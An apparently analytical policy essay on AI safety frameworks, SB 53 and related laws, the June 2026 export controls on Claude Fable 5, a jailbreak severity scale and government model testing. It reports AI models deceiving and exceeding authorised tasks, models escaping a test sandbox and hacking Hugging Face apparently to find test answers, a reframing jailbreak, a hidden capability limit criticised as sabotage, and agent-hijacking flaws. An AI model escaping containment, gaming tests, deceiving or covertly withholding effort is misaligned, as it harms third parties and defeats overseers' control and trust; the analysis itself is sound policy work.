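It is debatable whether these revisions broke the Seoul commitments. Governments had asked for a firm limit, and the signatories promised not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. But governments let each company set its own thresholds, and the companies can change them.

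### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Companies sometimes accept a loss because a model fails their own tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

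This is better evidence than a new policy document, because OpenAI gave up a launch. It counts against the view that frameworks never affect commercial decisions. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold it back. The company was also under investigation in several states after its models attacked another company in July. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision probably set OpenAI back by weeks.

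### Laws that enforce a company's own plan

Since 2025, several governments have tried to make frameworks enforceable without writing every safety rule themselves. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. Eight of the state's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening against the bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

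Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It was probably the product of recommendations from the governor's expert working group, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented it. Lobbying by the technology industry probably also weakened it, as Winshell (2025) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

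SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

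New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks from large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature had passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement as the first by a state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

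The EU goes further by setting legal duties, in its AI Act, for developers of the most powerful models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them. A company that signs the code writes its own safety framework, but the code lists risks the framework must cover and steps it must contain. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the legal duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines.

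| Law | Who writes the safety rules | Who can punish a breach | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | The company, within requirements set by the law and the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

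For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be about $300 million. To match that, California would have to prove 300 violations, each serious enough for the maximum penalty.

None of the state laws requires a regulator to approve a company's rules, as Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would. Under SB 53, California can punish a company for breaking its own plan but cannot reject a plan for being too weak. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step that gathers evidence for stronger policies later. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, provided the state receives the evidence.

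### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required extra protection against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not provided it.

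OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only if a model can also work independently for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and had given its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

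The dispute shows a weakness of enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. If a rule is unclear, the company can interpret it after the event, and the state has to prove that interpretation wrong. In this case, the company also chose the tests, so it supplied most of the evidence.

By September, the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. It promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

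OpenAI had instead tested both models under the Preparedness Framework, and said it was confident that it complied with the law. That testing may protect the public equally well against cyberattacks, the risk for which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its most severe rating. But according to the Midas Project, this older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so the missing tier could leave the public less protected against that danger.

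### What SB 53 missed

Loss of control had become a practical problem that July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and put them in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to outside software libraries, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently to find the answers to their test.

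Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The law covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED notes that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Under SB 53, a company can lose control of a powerful model many times without having to tell the state, as long as nobody is hurt. This is a serious gap if the aim is to track risk. Catastrophes are rare, so regulators need to learn from near misses, as aviation regulators do.

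In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have learned from the attack, but it had already suffered the embarrassment of disclosure, and a wider duty to report would also apply to its rivals. OpenAI also said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*).

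By then many states were pressing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers, and Alabama opened its own investigation. California had been preparing for such cases since the start of the year, when Attorney General Rob Bonta began building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

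California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant watch, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies.

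No court has yet tested these allegations. The FTC made voluntary privacy policies binding by treating broken promises as deception, and California is now trying something similar with statements about AI safety. The laws it chose let the state act on misleading claims in a blog post as well as those in a formal framework. The state can also ask the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter much more to the company than a fine of $1 million.

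According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission may be the most useful result of enforcement so far, because SB 53 did not require companies to disclose such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state apparently still doesn't have enough information to judge how dangerous the incidents were.

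### A specific promise, kept to the letter

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it restructure as a company that could eventually sell shares to the public. The deal kept OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in control of the business and required the foundation to appoint, within a year, another director who did not sit on the company's board.

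In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director. This raised the number of its eleven directors who were independent of the company's board from one to two. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, calls the appointment the bare minimum.

The critics have a point about independence. But unlike the White House commitments, OpenAI's promise about independent directors had a number and a date, and an official with legal power expected OpenAI to keep it. It did, though a second independent director may or may not make its models safer. Governments seem able to get compliance when they ask for something exact, so much depends on whether what they ask for improves safety.

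### Do companies promise less when they are liable?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weaker ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough assessment of a new model costs $3 million and that the state has a 20% chance of proving that a company skipped it. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $200,000, so a company that cared only about money would skip the assessment. It could avoid even that penalty by promising only to assess models "where appropriate".

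A bigger fine affects whether a company makes a promise more than whether it keeps one. With a $300 million fine, the expected penalty is $60 million, so a company that has promised the assessment will carry it out. But companies also have a much stronger reason not to promise it. Heavy penalties for broken promises therefore work best if the law also sets a minimum that every company must promise.

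The frameworks give mixed evidence about whether this is happening. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, so liability under that law is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. That timing fits the theory, but the competitive pressures Anthropic described could also explain the change. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it had already begun to distinguish its legal commitments from its voluntary policy.

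OpenAI's two documents, by contrast, suggest that legal requirements made it promise more. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework. Its legal framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation, as well as loss of control, and its four categories match the four risks that companies must assess under the EU code. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI then failed to publish the promised results for its next few models.

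Two companies are too few to settle the question, and no outsider knows what either would have written without the laws. The Future of Life Institute also found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. So far, legal pressure seems to have added more length than precision to the documents. Critics now have to work out which of a company's documents the law enforces.

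### Who has to prove that a model is dangerous?

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential proposal from Anthropic for a federal AI bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

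Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. The law would regulate Anthropic, so the company's preferences deserve some suspicion. But the case for involving a court is reasonable, because an official who can block any model at will could use that power to punish a company for unrelated reasons.

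By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. The White House had also given developers until 31 December to hire the external safety auditors that companies had promised in September's accord.

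Anthropic's draft and the MONITOR Act differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a company has to persuade the regulator that its model is safe enough, and loses sales until it does. Anthropic's draft would instead require officials to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent, using evidence that the company mostly holds. Such evidence can be hard to get. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, California needed subpoenas and several months to learn even roughly how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

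## Did the safeguard that brought Claude Fable 5 back to the market reduce risk?

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 without needing a judge's approval. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, and that evening the company shut off its two most powerful models worldwide. It brought them back after training a new classifier and making several promises. Officials and the company gave very different accounts of how dangerous the original problem had been.

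### Eighteen days in June

In April, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected organisations because it thought the model's skill at finding software flaws made a wider release too risky. By June, it believed its safeguards were strong enough for a public release. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners.

Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sending the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders seeking a reward had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get past the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

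Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon would not discuss the calls and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

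Accounts of the next day conflict. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and would not explain the threat. Officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

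According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. This may explain much of the conflict, since Anthropic could have been willing to fix a problem but not to shut down its main new product before it knew what the problem was.

In a letter, Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he was worried the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access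 to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, while another co-founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

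The government released the version with fewer safeguards first, to organisations that defend computer systems. A model's danger depends partly on who uses it, and these organisations are unlikely to attack such systems. This step matched the risk more closely than the original order, which had shut out allied governments and some of Anthropic's own employees.

### What Anthropic gave

Anthropic's most visible concession was a classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

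- Officials will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's evaluators.
- The company will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It will also share its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
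- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard.

Lutnick described the deal more broadly. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The deal may include other commitments, because he introduced these with "Among other things", as quoted in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Expert Insights).

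These promises are vague. Nobody outside the talks knows how early "earlier" access is, or how much computing power counts as significant. A court would struggle to say whether Anthropic had broken them, but Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls, without going to court, if the company fails to keep its commitments or if "circumstances change". This gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep officials satisfied, which will make people safer only if the officials are hard to satisfy without real improvements.

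### How serious was the bypass?

Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to look for security flaws in some programs, but they got much of the same help by presenting the work differently. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, says the programs contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted.

Anthropic found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably innocent.

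Moussouris agreed. She thought the report showed routine defensive work that nobody could block without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic had chosen her to read the report, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that models like Fable 5 are good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their view of AI models in general deserves weight, but Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that the other signatories had not yet read the report.

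Administration officials thought the bypass was much worse. They had asked the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave users access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. If so, it was close to a universal jailbreak. But the officials Fox Business quoted did not name anything Fable 5 had done that weaker models could not.

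Anthropic's account fits the public evidence better, but its comparison with weaker models answers a narrower question than the one officials were asking. The researchers had used flaws that weaker models could also find, so their results could not show whether the same approach would uncover flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's important claim is that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the public has to rely mostly on the company for it.

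### What a wider safety margin costs

The new classifier widened an already wide safety margin, and a wide margin means flagging many harmless requests. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 99 harmful requests and flag 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
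|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 99 | 9,999 |
| **Allowed** | 1 | 989,901 |

The filter correctly classifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones, yet about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless because harmless requests are so much more common. Any filter with the same accuracy would have a similar result when harmful requests are this rare.

Now suppose the company had started with a narrower margin that caught 95 harmful requests and wrongly flagged about 2,000 harmless ones (0.2%). Widening the margin would stop four more harmful requests and block about 8,000 more harmless ones, or 2,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. If each mistaken block delays a programmer by five minutes, programmers lose about 167 hours for each of those four requests.

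That lost time is worthwhile if the request would have helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, but not if it would have revealed a flaw that every security scanner already finds. If three of those four people get the same help from another model, the time lost rises to 667 hours for each harmful request the wider margin actually prevents.

Some of the people who lose time are defenders, which weakens the case that the safeguard reduced risk. A company that takes a week longer to find its own flaws gives attackers another week to use them. Moussouris made this complaint in July in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, pointing out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and so depend on the model with the stricter filters. She also thought other American developers would now feel pressure to make their filters too sensitive.

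Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gave a figure for the attacks the classifier blocks but not for how many more harmless requests it flags, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for the real product.

### Four tests of the new classifier

Anthropic would probably not have built this classifier in June without the government's pressure, because it regarded the behaviour as harmless and was already trying to reduce false positives. The deal therefore seems to have changed what the company did about the classifier. The other commitments are harder to attribute to the deal. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and said its four commitments mixed existing work with new proposals.

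There is no evidence that measured harm fell. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. But Anthropic trained the classifier on that technique, so the figure is a poor guide to how well it stops others. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8.

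Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is reassuring about Fable 5, although it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. It is weaker evidence that the new classifier reduced risk, because CAISI's researchers apparently thought just as highly of the old safeguards, which had alarmed officials.

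The classifier's worst result is that it shifts requests to other models. A user who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could get it from several other companies' models, and may not have to leave Anthropic's website. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own filters stop the request, the block mainly changes which model answers.

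It is less clear whether the safeguard lasted. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quoted Anthropic as saying that the figure was an average for users of Claude Code, its programming tool, compared with the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

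The 60% cut in blocked requests two months after the controls ended does not show whether protection fell, even though it looks like a retreat. In the invented example, the filter blocks 10,098 requests, and a 60% cut leaves about 4,039. Those could include all 99 harmful requests, if the cut removed only mistaken blocks, or none of them. To find out, someone would have to rerun the attacks from June, and others like them, against the new filter.

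When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had said openly that it would refine the classifiers to reduce false positives. It had commercial reasons to do so. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Over time, a company will feel more pressure to loosen a filter than to tighten it, because customers notice a mistaken block immediately, while officials may never notice a missed attack.

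Anthropic also loosened the biology filter, but that is weak evidence about the effect of the June deal. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The retrained filter released in August cut biology interventions by about 85%, mostly benefiting people who asked about things like symptoms and lab results. It still blocks subjects that could help someone make a weapon, such as virology and toxicology.

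### The case that the change was for show

Critics of the deal can argue that the classifier did little to reduce risk. It blocked behaviour that weaker models could reproduce, and sent blocked users to one of those models. A company source told Thomas and colleagues that the flaws that had worried the government were already public and that developers had already fixed them. On this view, a filter with a 99% success rate suited both sides because Lutnick needed a result to justify two weeks of disruption and Anthropic needed its product back on the market.

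Officials' comments on the dispute support this reading. They complained at least as much about Anthropic's manner as about its model, whereas officials who wanted to reduce the danger would presumably have asked for test results. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and been "overly confident". Willison quoted a news report in which another such source suggested that a change of attitude might resolve the dispute, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

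The government also put export controls only on Anthropic's models, although Wingrove and Metz reported that it later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the behaviour in Amazon's report did not reach it either. Senator Mark Warner, who favours stricter rules for AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. Sacks denied any link with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

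Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that when the controls partly ended on 26 June, outsiders still could not tell how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Officials may have had good reasons to keep the details of the bypass secret, since they might help attackers, but they could have published CAISI's overall findings without explaining the technique. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercuts global safety.

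### Why an official might still have insisted

On 12 June, an official knew much less than anyone did two weeks later. In April, Anthropic had said Mythos-class abilities were too dangerous for the public. Two days after it released them behind filters, a company with a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success reported that the filters had failed. Several other companies called too. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor, but it might have said that whether or not it was true, because its flagship product was at stake.

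Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official thought there was a 2% chance that the bypass reached the model's most dangerous abilities, and that if it did, attackers would do $10 billion of damage each week the model stayed available. The expected damage would be $200 million a week. If a shutdown cost users, defenders and Anthropic a total of $50 million a week, the official should insist on it, even while believing that the alarm was probably false. With these figures, a shutdown is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.5%.

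By the same reasoning, the official should let the model return if testing lowers the estimated chance from 2% to 0.1%, because the expected damage would fall to $10 million a week. The official's best argument therefore supports a pause and a quick test of how far the bypass reached, such as trying the same approach on flaws that only the strongest models can find. It gives less support to a new filter. If the tests found nothing, the filter would burden users and add little protection, and if they found something serious, a filter aimed at one technique might not be enough.

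A government may also want to punish a careless reply to a warning, even if the problem proves harmless. If companies learn that they can dismiss credible warnings, one of them will eventually dismiss one about something terrible. Ayres and Braithwaite would recognise this as escalation against a firm that fails to cooperate. They would also want the government to try a smaller penalty first and to be clear about what the firm had done wrong. The government called Anthropic at lunchtime with a 90-minute deadline and no details, which made it hard for the company to show that it was taking the problem seriously.

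The official's case justifies a short shutdown much better than it justifies the classifier. It also depends on officials using the time to find out how dangerous the bypass was. CAISI did test the safeguards, which counts in the government's favour. But the order shut out everyone, including the defenders who used Mythos 5, and two weeks passed before even some of them regained access.

### A scale for jailbreaks

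The two sides might have settled the matter faster if they had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with partners including Amazon. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results.

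| Measure | Question | What people knew about Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Not at all, by Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | On how many different tasks or targets does it work? | Officials and Anthropic disagreed |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into an attack? | Moussouris described several manual steps |
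| Discoverability | How easily could attackers obtain it? | Amazon reported it privately, but the press soon described it |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, assessors stop there and rate it CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been very serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

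This is a sensible way to rank known dangers, and it would stop officials from treating every bypass as an emergency. But by Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would score zero, so the assessors would never consider how broad the bypass was, which was what officials most needed to know. Researchers who find a way past a safeguard will often try it first on something easy or harmless, so assessors using the scale could dismiss a broad jailbreak because of the task chosen to demonstrate it.

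It would help if, before giving a jailbreak a zero, assessors tried it on a few hard problems that weaker models fail. The draft lets assessors raise a score they think understates the real risk, but forbids them to lower one. Because they have this discretion, it matters who the assessors are. If the company scores jailbreaks of its own model, officials will have the same reason to doubt the company that they had on 12 June.

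If a jailbreak is scored by how much it lets users do beyond what other models allow, its score falls as rival models improve, even if the total danger to the public has grown. This measure is suitable for deciding whether to shut down one company's model, because a shutdown would achieve little if rivals can do the same things, but it is a poor guide to whether the whole industry needs stronger safeguards.

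### The limits on AI research that users changed in a day

While the government was pressing Anthropic to block more, customers had just made the company change another safeguard much faster. That safeguard was a hidden limit on the model's help for people developing advanced AI, and Anthropic had disclosed it only in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Users got a notice when a cybersecurity request went to a weaker model, but not when this limit weakened an answer. Anthropic said the limit avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

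Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that within hours of the launch, AI researchers were accusing the company of sabotage. Some objected to the secrecy because they could no longer tell whether a bad answer was deliberate. Others objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that it let Anthropic use its best model to advance AI while holding back everyone else.

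The next day Anthropic admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". According to Fortune (2026), blocked requests would from then on visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own software to the model would also get a reason for the block. The change gave some critics the honesty they had asked for, but it kept the limit that others wanted removed.

The change may have made the safeguard slightly easier to evade, because people who know a filter caught their request can reword it and try again. It was probably still worth it, since honest users could trust the model's other answers again. Neither side produced evidence on whether the limit made AI development safer.

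The users had an easier task than the officials because they could read what the safeguard did in Anthropic's own document and could take their business elsewhere. They were also complaining about a problem that affected them directly. Someone whose hospital or bank suffers a cyberattack may never have used Fable 5 and so may have no subscription to cancel. Such people depend on officials to press for safeguards, which is a good reason for governments to bargain over safeguards and to check whether the ones they win do any good.

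## Do companies build different safeguards when the government's test is published or secret?

The public can't read most of the US government's test for advanced models. China publishes the standard that a chatbot should meet before launch, including the number of questions and the pass mark. A company that knows the questions can train its product to pass without making it much safer. Keeping the questions secret makes that harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the government asked for or what it got.

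### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government test their models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026, by which time the center had renegotiated the two older ones. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, some of which take place on classified systems, and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims.

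This kind of testing can change a safeguard. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI's researchers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the company's own account, but it describes a specific weakness that no standard list of questions would have included.

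The public learned about this only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI did publish some evaluations, mostly of Chinese models, until the administration stopped it from publishing in June 2026. In May, the Commerce Department had taken down its web page about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026), and Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI was withholding findings on how Chinese models manipulate content (Khanna, 2026).

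### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export controls on Fable 5. The order created the category of a covered frontier model, meaning one advanced enough to fall under a voluntary government review before release. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process as follows:

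1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as covered.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

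This section of the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or any other requirement to get permission before a release. The order doesn't say how long a model may stay with the trusted partners before everyone else gets it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that press reports of a 30-day wait before public release misread the text, and that the restricted stage could in principle last indefinitely. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review itself, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

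Although the threshold is secret, every developer knows that the government will measure hacking ability and that the order sets up no equivalent test for help with biological weapons or for models that escape their developer's control. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a company seeking approval therefore has a reason to put its effort into cyber safeguards, even if it never sees a test question.

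### Two weeks with GPT-5.6

Before officials had finished designing the review, they applied something like it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

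The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 approved customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

OpenAI had already built most of the safeguards. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time (measured on a standard AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. In high-risk cases, a classifier that detected signs of misuse could pause the answer while a larger model reviewed the whole conversation. OpenAI also said the model did not reach the most severe cyber rating in its Preparedness Framework.

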